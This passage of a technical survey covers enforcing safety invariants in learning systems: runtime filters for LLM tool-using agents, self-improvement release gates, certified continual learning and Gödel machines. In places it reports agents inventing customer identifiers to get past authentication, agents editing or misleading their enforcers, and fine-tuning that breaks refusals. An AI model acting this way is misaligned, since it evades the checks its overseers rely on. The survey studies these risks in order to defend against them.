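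The proof covers every disturbance within stated bounds, including unlikely ones, because a disturbance with a probability of 5% may still occur at some point on a long drive. The threshold of 42.8 metres assumes no disturbance. If a slope or a gust could accelerate the car forward by up to 1 m/s², the threshold would rise to 53.5 metres. Allowing for larger disturbances keeps the car safe in more conditions but makes it drive more cautiously.

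### When the model of the world is wrong

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but the controller still assumes 5. At 43 metres from the obstacle, it lets the car accelerate as before. Stopping then takes 51 metres but only 41 remain, so the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the car can brake as hard as it does on a dry road.

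To detect such cases, Fulton and Platzer also derive a model monitor, which compares what happened in each cycle with what the equations allow. After a tenth of a second of braking on the wet road, the car has slowed by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5, and the monitor reports a mismatch, but by then the car no longer has room to stop. Such a monitor helps when the first mismatch appears well before the danger, for example at an earlier junction.

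After a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm lets the learner take any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model now known to be false and may exclude the one action that would help. In a refined version, the learner earns a reward for bringing the observations back into line with the model's predictions. In experiments this quickly returned the agent to conditions that the model described. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the guarantee is lost unless the deviation from the model has a known limit. The water-tank shield has the same weakness, though less visibly. If behaviour occurs that the model excludes, the shield's game counts it as a win for the agent, and from then on the shield permits everything.

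Another option is to keep several models at once. A car could start with one model for dry roads and one for wet roads, and accelerate only when that is safe under both. At 20 m/s that requires 53.0 metres. Once the car has braked at 5 m/s², it can discard the wet-road model, and the threshold falls to 42.8 metres. Fulton and Platzer show that such a system stays safe while it learns, provided that one of its models is accurate, so the invariant holds even though the enforcer itself learns. That condition fails if rain starts after the car has discarded the wet-road model.

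### Rules for agents that use tools

Like a self-driving car, an agent built on a language model acts through a narrow interface. To pay a bill or delete a file, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. A filter can examine the request before the software acts on it.

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a small language for writing such filters. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a bank transfer and the recipient is not a family member, it must ask the user first. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination leaves the decision to the model, so a rule that relies on it gives no guarantee independent of the model's training.

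Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robot. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, but with rules it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The rules also lowered its success on harmless tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took a few milliseconds, compared with about ten seconds for a whole task. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules caught over 90% of risky programs. In that test, though, the rules only flagged programs for Wang and colleagues to inspect, so the final decisions also depended on expert judgement.

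Many important rules concern the order of actions, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C to enforce such rules. It keeps a trace of the agent's tool calls, including inputs, outputs and relevant facts from the tools' databases. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether the longer trace can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, the model has to generate a different call. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied before a call, it also complies afterwards, which is the second condition of the induction.

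They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge whether the agent is following a written policy. The tests came from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gave these results:

| Guard | Average compliance, all open-weight models | Shop tasks completed within the rules, Qwen3-32B |
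|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The theorem predicts full compliance, so the last column is more informative. Enforcing the rules with Agent-C did not make more tasks fail. With GPT-5, a leading model at the time, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and the rate of completed tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both Agent-C and AgentSpec. They say AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to facts in a tool's database, such as whether a refund is going to the card that paid for the order.

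Agent-C's guarantee is weaker than a shield's in one respect. A shield allows an action only if the agent can keep obeying the rules whatever the environment does, while Agent-C allows a call if at least one compliant continuation exists. The difference matters little for prohibitions, but it matters for a rule such as "after opening a file, close it". Agent-C lets the agent open the file because it could close it later, but nothing makes the agent do so. If the agent stops early, the run ends in an error state, and the theorem about completed runs does not apply. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. A real shop would have to prevent such changes, since customers and staff edit the same orders.

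### What happens after a block

When a check blocks an agent's action, the agent must find a permitted way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checks intercepted non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative within the turn limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, adds that in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check.

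*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case where fixed checks raised the success rate because the actions they blocked would have corrupted data beyond repair. The studies differ in their models, rules and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Blocking probably helps when an acceptable action exists and the agent can find it, and Agent-C is built to keep the model searching for one. The evidence is still thin. Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the nine main claims they examined, and each of the seven rests on only one or two studies.

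Failing to finish a task does not violate a safety invariant, so a filter that blocked every action would satisfy most prohibitions. But a firm whose agent fails at most of its tasks is likely to loosen the rules, and no proof about the agent covers that decision.

### Release gates for software that changes itself

The rules above hold while the model changes, but the software around the model changes too. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to preserve a set of invariants through both kinds of change. The test case is Antahkarana, an open system for running agents that keep learning. A component called the control ring checks every action the model proposes. If the ring allows the action, it issues a token, which is a signed permit for that one action. Tools do not act without a token.

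Soni describes exhaustive checks of three properties:

- No action reaches a tool without a valid, matching token that the ring issued in the same time step.
- Once a supervisor has paused or stopped an agent, the agent takes no action in any later step.
- No token works twice.

The checker examines a small model of the coordination logic, not the full software. The model contains the time steps, verdicts, tokens, tools and supervisor commands. At the size Soni chose, it can reach 291 states. The checker visits every one, and all three properties hold in each.

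A faulty checker might approve everything, so Soni also gives it models that are broken on purpose. In one, an action can bypass the ring, in another, an agent can continue after a stop command, and in a third, a token can work more than once. The checker found the shortest sequence leading to each violation, and these sequences were 4, 8 and 5 steps long, respectively. The broken models are a permanent part of the test suite, so a release fails if the checker stops catching them.

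Soni then released six more versions of Antahkarana, adding capabilities that included memory, tool use, groups of agents and a procedure for self-improvement. Before writing each new capability, Soni wrote the tests it would have to pass, and the suite grew from 122 tests to 563. The first of these releases added three capabilities without requiring any new invariant. Soni reports that six action-safety invariants held unchanged throughout, though the paper describes model checks for only three of them.

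This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an exhaustive check of an unchanged model must give the same answer every time. The code, however, can stop matching the model between releases. Soni tests the match by replaying traces of the system's behaviour through the model, which accepted a million legal traces and rejected a handmade bypass. But the million traces were synthetic, and real use may take paths they miss. Soni acknowledges that the check is bounded, that the record proves nothing about future releases, and that all the results come from Soni's own tests.

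The three properties also don't guarantee that the ring's verdicts are right. A verdict depends on a score for novelty and risk, and the scoring function lies outside the 291-state model. If a harmful action gets a low score, the ring can issue a token for it and every checked property will still hold. Soni tested the scoring by experiment, and the system blocked all 432 attacks in a collection of instructions designed to hijack an agent.

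The more original part of the design is its rule for changes that the system makes to its own policy. The system may adopt a stricter policy automatically if the change passes the tests, but a looser one requires a person's approval. In a demonstration, the system made its policy stricter by lowering the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59. Because the policy can never become looser than the last version a person approved, small relaxations cannot accumulate as they can with a predecessor gate. A proposal also cannot alter the tests or the checker, because the proposal format has no way to refer to them. The likely drawback is that the system becomes steadily more restrictive until somebody intervenes.

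### Keeping the enforcer out of reach

All these guarantees assume that the learner cannot change the enforcer. This condition is hard to meet when an agent has broad access to a computer. AgentSpec, for example, intercepts a function in the software that runs the agent. If the agent can edit that software, the enforcer is part of the agent's state, and a proof that treats it as fixed no longer applies. A designer can avoid this by running the enforcer under a separate account or on another machine.

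The enforcer's code may also contain mistakes, although proving such code correct is becoming cheaper. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks about systems software, for about $14 each on average.

An agent that cannot alter the filter may still be able to mislead it. One of Agent-C's example rules lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up a customer by e-mail address and the result matches the order's owner. The rule does not check that the person in the conversation supplied the address, so an agent that remembered the owner's address from an earlier session could satisfy it on behalf of a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests rules of this kind on recorded runs from security benchmarks, concludes that such rules depend on trustworthy records of where information came from. Limiting what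 a stored memory may authorise is another way to address this problem.

### Which harms a rule can reach

A filter can enforce a rule only if someone can state it in terms of what the filter observes. "Be careful with money" is too vague for that, and even clear requirements are easy to mistranslate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated English descriptions into a formal planning language. Its syntax was valid 96.1% of the time, but its meaning was right only 24.8% of the time. Newer models do better, and Kamath and colleagues found that leading models could write Agent-C's rules from English.

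Rules can be too narrow or too broad. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, one rule protected only the system files named in its examples, while another banned the robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant. Generic rules can also be too broad. In the study of recorded runs, they fired on 29.3% of the harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

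Defenders of external rules can reply that they don't need to define good behaviour, because many serious harms require one of a few actions that are easy to check. An agent may have many bad reasons for sending money to the wrong person, but it still has to use a payment system to send it. AgentSpec's results give this reply some support, since twelve rules covered 250 hazardous situations for the robot, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of them.

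The reply works best when the tools are narrow. The robot could only take actions such as picking up, pouring or switching on, so a rule could refer to the action and the object. The coding agent's only tool ran Python programs, which can do almost anything. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for it and expect new kinds of risk to need more. A designer can help by replacing a general tool with specific ones, such as a payment function with a fixed limit in place of a web browser, but the agent will then be able to do less.

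Some harms involve no tool call. If a model tells a patient the wrong dose or talks a user into a bad investment, the harmful output is ordinary text, and no simple condition separates it from good advice. A guarantee against such harms has to cover the model's own outputs, which further training can change.

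## Neural networks certified to stay correct after retraining

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors on the current examples, but it doesn't protect what the network learned from earlier ones. Because the same weights contribute to many answers, a change that corrects one answer can spoil another. This causes catastrophic forgetting, and in bad cases a network loses an old skill almost entirely while learning a new one.

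A common test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The experimenter divides the ten digits into five pairs and trains a network on one pair after another, without going back. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training left a network with 19% accuracy across all ten digits. A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about the same. A network trained on all ten digits together scored 98%.

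### Remedies without a guarantee

Some remedies add a penalty to the training objective. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much the old task depends on each weight, and penalises changes to a weight in proportion to that estimate and to the square of the change. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises differences between the network's outputs and those of the old version.

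Wołczyk and colleagues tried both on the digit pairs, in three versions of the test. In the easiest version, the network knows which pair each image comes from. In the next, it doesn't know the pair but chooses between only two answers, each of which covers one digit from every pair. In the hardest, it has to pick one of the ten digits. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was as follows:

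| Training method | Pair known | Pair unknown, two answers | Pair unknown, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| All digits at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

In the hardest version EWC made no difference, and LwF preserved about half of what the network should have known.

Another remedy is to freeze some weights. If every task gets its own part of the network and training never changes the older parts, the network cannot forget earlier tasks. But using the right part requires knowing which task each input belongs to, and outside the laboratory this information is often missing. Less strict versions change only a few weights in a shared network. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) tested such a method on a language model with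 half a billion parameters, updating only selected slots in an added memory. The model gained 2.5 points on medical exam questions, compared with 5.4 for full fine-tuning, but lost much less of its general ability than with full fine-tuning.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. It is usually the practical choice for large language models, because penalties such as EWC need reliable importance estimates for billions of weights, as *MSSR* (2026) points out. Language models can also write the old examples themselves. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They first had the model generate text, and during fine-tuning they penalised any change in its predictions on that text. This almost entirely prevented the drop in scores that fine-tuning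 otherwise caused on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Replay has a limit, because a model needs spare capacity to learn without overwriting what it already learned. When Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on far more text than usual, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. They also found that training fewer weights does not by itself prevent forgetting. In one of their tests, LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, learned less than full fine-tuning and still forgot more.

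All these results are averages on chosen tests. Penalties and replay make forgetting less likely but don't rule it out, so a developer has to evaluate every new version, including for properties unrelated to the new data. For example, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on mathematics problems can break a model's refusals.

### A safe region of weights

Before anyone proposes an update, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) works out the region within which the weights may move, and then keeps every update inside it. If this succeeds, the old skill does not need to be tested again.

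Let θ stand for all the weights of a network that has learned a task. An update mechanism M takes θ and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. A function φ scores the network's error on one example. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mechanism is δ-safe if, for every possible dataset D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here E is the average over the old task's inputs *x* and correct answers *y*. With δ = 0.1, the updated network must still answer at least 90% of the old task's inputs correctly.

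"Every possible dataset" includes data full of wrong labels and data chosen by an attacker. No mechanism can guarantee that a network will learn something useful from arbitrary data, so the definition doesn't cover performance on the new task. A mechanism that never changes the weights is therefore δ-safe if the original network met the requirement.

The useful cases come from a locally invariant domain, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define as a connected region T of possible weights that contains θ and in which every point satisfies the bound. A developer can then make any update mechanism safe by projection. If the proposed weights lie outside T, the system replaces them with the nearest point inside. The property P is "the weights are in T", and it holds by induction because the starting weights are in T and projection always returns a point in T. Designers of adaptive flight controllers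 also use projection, but there an engineer has to supply the permitted range for the gain, whereas here a program computes T from data.

For example, a network with a single neuron, *y* = *wx*, might be required to output at least 1.5 for a task's only input, *x* = 2. Any *w* of at least 0.75 is then safe. If retraining on new data would lower *w* from 1 to 0.6, the output would fall to 1.2, so projection sets *w* to 0.75, which gives an output of exactly 1.5. An update to *w* = 3 would be left unchanged.

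A second task requires the output for x = 1 to be at most 1.2, so *w* must also be at most 1.2. The intersection of the two regions runs from 0.75 to 1.2, and any weight in it satisfies both tasks, even if the developer has deleted the data for both. A third task that needs an output of at least 1.1 for x = 1 narrows the range to between 1.1 and 1.2. If a fourth task then needs *w* = 2, the network cannot learn it, because the earlier guarantees still restrict *w* to that range.

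### Computing the region

A division gives the safe region for one weight, but with thousands of weights the region has an irregular shape, and finding the largest one exactly is intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look mainly for boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Projection onto a box moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. To intersect two boxes, one takes the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each weight.

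Interval bound propagation checks a box of permitted weights by carrying a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose the input is 2 and passes through two layers with one weight each, and both weights may lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. After the first layer the value lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and after the second between 1.62 and 2.42. This one calculation shows that the output exceeds 1.5 for every combination of permitted weights. In a classifier, if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is the certified accuracy. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

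These bounds are sound but often too wide, because a range doesn't record how two values vary together. If two neurons copy the same value between 1.8 and 2.2 and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. A box can therefore fail the check even though every network in it is correct.

The search for a large box has to balance its size against the error bound. It uses the function

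L = size(T) + λ(δ − B(T))

where B(T) is the interval bound on the average error. The program alternates between two steps. It adjusts the limits of the box to increase L, and it adjusts λ, which works as a price on errors and rises when B(T) exceeds δ. This is a primal-dual method. Counting right answers gives no slope for the search to follow, so during the search the program measures the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The final check goes back to counting right answers. If the search goes badly, the result is a small box or a failed check, and the developer has lost only computing time.

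Boxes from early in the search left more room to learn the next task than the largest box did. As the search went on, it enlarged the box by letting weights that hardly affect the output vary more, while keeping the most influential ones almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them later.

A small sample of data from the next task can also be used to steer the search. In the hardest version of the digit test, a network confined to an unsteered box reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair. With the sample, and with 82.5% of the weights frozen, it reached 73% on average. Steering without future data never got beyond 39%. Results varied a great deal between runs, but the gap is wide enough to show that a certified network learns much better when its developers know roughly what it will have to learn.

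### From a sample to the whole task

The definition of δ-safety concerns all the inputs the old task could produce, but a developer can only check a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the margin to subtract from the certified accuracy on *N* independent samples to be right with probability 1 − β:

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

At 99% confidence, the margin is about 4.8 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.5 points for 10,000. If the certified accuracy of a box is 92% on 1,000 samples, then with 99% confidence every network in the box has a true accuracy of at least 87.2% on the old task. One set of samples can cover infinitely many networks because an example counts as correct only if every network in the box classifies it correctly.

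The inequality assumes that the box was fixed before the samples were drawn. Suppose the input of the single neuron varies evenly between 1 and 3, and the output must always be at least 1.5. A search that uses five sampled inputs, the smallest of them 1.6, will accept every weight from about 0.94 upwards. At 0.94, all five samples pass, but about 30% of new inputs fail. Five samples all land above 1.6 about one time in six. Because the search stretches the box until the samples it uses only just pass, the pass rate on those samples tends to overstate the pass rate on new inputs. Samples drawn after the search has finished don't have this bias.

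Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out evaluation set and warn that without a sampling correction a guarantee may be meaningless. In their printed algorithm, however, the search for the box uses the training dataset. A certificate computed that way holds for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality does not extend it to new ones. Also, if a developer saves ten boxes and certifies each at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can approach 10%. Restoring 99% confidence for all ten together raises the margin for 10,000 samples from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

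### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on digits, photographs and text. In the digit test, retraining could change the whole network, but the network was small, with two convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image) and one other layer. When the network was given the pair each digit came from, every method maintained accuracy on the old digits. In the two harder versions, accuracy fell as tasks were added. The certified network performed about as well there as networks trained with EWC or LwF, and it also had a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Training on the first two tasks, including the search, took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

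The experiments on photographs used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and ResNet18, a standard image network. The whole network was trained on the first task, then frozen except for a small classifier at the end. When the task was to decide whether an image showed an animal, the certified method had higher measured accuracy than the alternatives. Its certified minimum was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved in practice, as expected of a worst case. When the task was to choose among all the classes, every method did badly.

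The text experiments changed even less of the model. A frozen language model from OpenAI, Voyage AI or another developer converted each comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a single linear layer learned to sort the embeddings into hateful and harmless. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained this layer on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and certified a box for its accuracy there, giving both classes equal weight. They then updated the layer on five other collections, which included tweets and messages with emoji. In a second experiment, they updated an English sentiment classifier on texts in other languages.

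In both experiments the certificates guaranteed a substantial part of the original accuracy. Measured accuracy on the old task stayed above the guaranteed level, and accuracy on the new task was sometimes a little lower than without constraints. In several cases it beat a baseline trained with EWC. But the hate-speech baseline always used M2-BERT embeddings, so some of the advantage may come from better ones.

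Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified the accuracy of a small classifier that takes a language model's output as input. No weight in any language model changed, so they are generous in describing these results as the first evidence that formal guarantees against forgetting and loss of alignment are possible in real applications of language models. The result is still useful to a company that retrains a content filter every week, provided that the embeddings stay the same. If the supplier replaces the embedding model, the classifier receives different numbers for the same comment and the certificate no longer applies.

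### InterContiNet and the price of a hard limit

InterContiNet, which Wołczyk and colleagues proposed in 2022, already used nested boxes. For each task, it trains the weights inside the box left by the previous task. It then starts from the largest box that fits around the new weights and shrinks it until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. In one run on images of clothing, the network had 95.3% accuracy after its first task. With the fraction set at 95%, its accuracy on that task's training images could not fall below 90.5%, whatever it learned later.

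On the digit pairs, InterContiNet scored 98.9% when given the pair, better than any other method trained on the tasks in sequence. It scored 77.8% with two possible answers and 40.7% with ten, between EWC and LwF in both cases. The hard limits reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10. With the pair given, InterContiNet reached 72.6%, about 20 points below LwF's 93.0%, though LwF lacks InterContiNet's guarantee.

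The certified minimum is also a poor forecast of how much the network will retain. With the fraction set at only 5%, accuracy on the first clothing task stayed above 90% throughout the run, though Wołczyk and colleagues note that this could change with further training.

InterContiNet computes its guarantee on the training data and adds no margin for sampling error. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also criticise its shrinking procedure as unstable, noting that one setting ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰ across the original experiments. In their own digit test, InterContiNet's boxes tended to shrink to almost nothing, and training took 70 seconds, compared with 43 for their method. The newer method finds boxes in a clearly better way, but both methods depend on interval bounds and share the main weakness of those bounds.

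### Depth and accumulated tasks

Interval bounds work poorly in deep networks because the allowed change in each weight shrinks as layers are added. For example, a chain of layers might have one weight each, all close to 1, and be required to keep its output above 1.5 when the input is 2. With one layer, the weight can fall by 25%. With two layers, each weight can fall by 13%, and with ten layers by less than 3%. The limits have to be this narrow, since larger reductions in all ten weights would break the requirement. In a wide network, interval arithmetic also overestimates how much the output can change, which narrows the limits further.

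The early layers are affected most, because uncertainty there passes through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to end up effectively frozen, while the last ones can still change somewhat. In their work with large models, they froze all but the end of the network from the start. But Cursor updates all of Composer's weights in each cycle, and these experiments give no evidence that a useful box exists for such a model.

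Successive tasks have a similar effect, because the intersection of boxes can shrink but never grow. A system that learns for long enough may run out of room, as the single neuron did at its fourth task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a solution for developers who keep some old data. When learning stalls, the program computes a new box around the current weights and checks it against stored examples from all the earlier tasks. With 15,000 stored examples, this raised accuracy considerably in the hardest digit test. However, each recalculation drew only 200 examples per task, which gives a margin of 10.7 points at 99% confidence, so a tight guarantee would require far more.

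Someone must also apply the projection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of a model could let customers fine-tune it freely within a certified box. A customer with a copy of the weights can ignore the box, but anyone who receives the fine-tuned model can detect this by checking each weight against its two limits.

### Proving the property again

The alternative is to let training change the weights freely, then deploy each new version only if the property can be proved for it. The developer doesn't have to predict which changes are safe, but needs a new proof after every update, and proving something about even a modest network can take a long time. Several groups have tried to shorten the process by reusing the previous proof.

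Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, worked with a one-tenth-scale model car that steered by camera. A neural network computed the next point to drive towards from each image. The proof for the original network records a range for every neuron, layer by layer, and shows that the output stays in the safe range. After retraining, a program checks whether values within one layer's old ranges still produce values within the next layer's old ranges under the new weights. If every layer passes, the new network's output also stays in the safe range. The checks are independent, so they can run at the same time.

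When interval arithmetic fails to show that an old proof still holds, exact arithmetic on one or two layers can sometimes show it. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the range of inputs grows slightly, and the interval bound on a neuron rises from 12 to 12.4, which is above the recorded limit. The neuron's true maximum is 6.2, because the two neurons that raise its value can't both be large for the same input. An exact solver finds this maximum quickly, and the rest of the old proof remains valid.

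When the range of inputs widened but the weights stayed the same, the second proof took as little as 0.16% of the time of the first. After retraining, it took between 4% and 38%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. Cheng and Yan kept the convolutions fixed and verified only the layers after them, because the tools of the time could not handle the full network.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse a different part of the proof. Their tool, IVAN, builds on verifiers that always reach an answer by dividing a hard problem into cases, such as "this neuron is active" and "this neuron is inactive". Most of the effort goes into finding a good way to divide the problem. IVAN keeps the divisions that helped with the old network, drops those that didn't, and uses the result as its starting point for the new one. On average, it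 was 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The best case was 43 times as fast. The old and new networks must have the same architecture, and reuse helps most when the weights have changed little.

Faster proofs do not help if retraining has destroyed the property. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) measured how often this happens. They took networks with verified properties and retrained them in the ordinary way. The image classifiers had 50 properties, each stating that small changes to a chosen image would not change the answer, and all 50 failed after retraining on new classes. Of 42 ACAS Xu networks, 5 lost their verified property. All 10 fairness properties of an income classifier survived, probably because its new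 data resembled the old.

Pham and Sun's own method uses the recorded ranges during training. It adds a few examples from the inputs that each property covers and penalises neurons that leave their ranges. It then rechecks the properties. If one fails, it adjusts individual neurons to bring them back into range and loosens ranges that are stricter than the property needs. The method preserved every property in all four sets of networks. In one ACAS Xu network, the repair lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

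Pham and Sun prove only that any certificate still on the list is valid, because their algorithm drops a certificate and continues when a repair fails. To make a certified property an invariant, a developer would have to reject any update that loses its certificate. The system would then keep its old weights, which is safe but may leave it with outdated behaviour.

Research in 2026 has not yet brought proof reuse to large models. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, which are ranges at a middle layer that a verifier has already shown to lead to the right answer. When the range for a new query fits inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. A template has to be wide to cover many queries, but with a wide range the verifier can't tell whether many neurons are active, and the proof tends to fail.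 In their study of these limits, which used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, Das and colleagues found that for some networks templates are very unlikely to save any time. Their improved method was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one.

Work on large language models has mostly taken other approaches. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) constrains both the weights and the internal activations during fine-tuning, on the grounds that constraining only one is not enough. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives upper limits on expected forgetting. Such a limit can help a developer choose a learning rate, but an individual training run can still forget much more.

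### What the property covers

The two approaches also tend to protect different kinds of property. Pham and Sun preserved a property in ACAS Xu that requires the network never to report "no conflict" for any input within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify average accuracy with a confidence level, which, like a minimum refusal rate, does not specify which inputs the network gets wrong.

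Both kinds of property concern inputs that somebody described or collected before the update. The certificate for the hate-speech filter covers comments like those in Jigsaw. If people invent new insults, the filter's accuracy on the comments it now receives can fall sharply while the certificate remains true. Such new inputs are a common reason for retraining, and the developer needs labelled examples of them before anyone can certify the model's performance on them.

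## Agents that must prove each change to themselves safe

The proofs so far have come from engineers or separate programs, not from the system that learns. An agent that could write such proofs itself could also choose its own updates, including updates to the program that checks the proofs. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such an agent in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

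### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. A typical utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

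The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It looks for a proof that ends in the "target theorem":

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Both sides are expected utilities that account for computing time. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the machine's software, including the searcher. The instructions for building proofs allow only valid steps, so checking a finished proof is trivial.

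The right-hand side already accounts for better rewrites the machine may find if it keeps searching. A rewrite with a small immediate gain therefore fails the test if waiting would be worth more. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should set off now, and it can work out the best route later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

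### What the machine keeps fixed

The machine may rewrite any part of its software, including its axioms and even its utility function, provided it can prove that the change is better according to its current utility function. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete its proof searcher. The invariant is a property of the machine's history, namely that every rewrite so far was proved, from the axioms in force at the time, to raise expected utility as the machine then defined it.

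Each proof in Schmidhuber's design covers the rest of the machine's life. This is his answer to the concern that proving changes one at a time works like a predecessor gate, under which small losses can add up. Expected utility includes the effects of all later rewrites that the current one makes possible, so a rewrite that would lead to a harmful successor fails the test. If this works, the original utility function governs the whole series of rewrites, even after the machine has replaced that function.

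The guarantee depends on the axioms. A contradiction among them would let the searcher prove anything, and a false description of the world would mislead the machine just as the dry-road model misled the car on a wet road. The utility function also has to include whatever people want to protect. Because the machine maximizes an expected value, it can accept a small chance of disaster for a large likely gain. A rule such as "no payment above 500 euros without approval" is safe only if the function penalizes a breach by more than any gain it could bring.

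The machine also has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This is a weak defence, since people regularly adopt changes on the basis of good test results, and machine learning has advanced mostly this way.

### The Löbian obstacle

A proof about a rewrite has to cover what the rewritten machine will do, and that machine will act on its own proofs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described an obstacle to such reasoning in a draft on "tiling" agents, whose properties repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Fallenstein and Soares, also at MIRI, set out the argument for a simple agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

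The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests better ones. Each suggestion comes with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The proof is written in a formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the fallback.

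Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a new version that has the same design and uses the same T. It has to prove that the new version will always do at least as well as the fallback. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The new version departs from the fallback only if T proves that the chosen action is at least as good. The agent can confirm this by reading the new version's code.
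2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
3. Therefore, whatever the new version does will be at least as good as the fallback.

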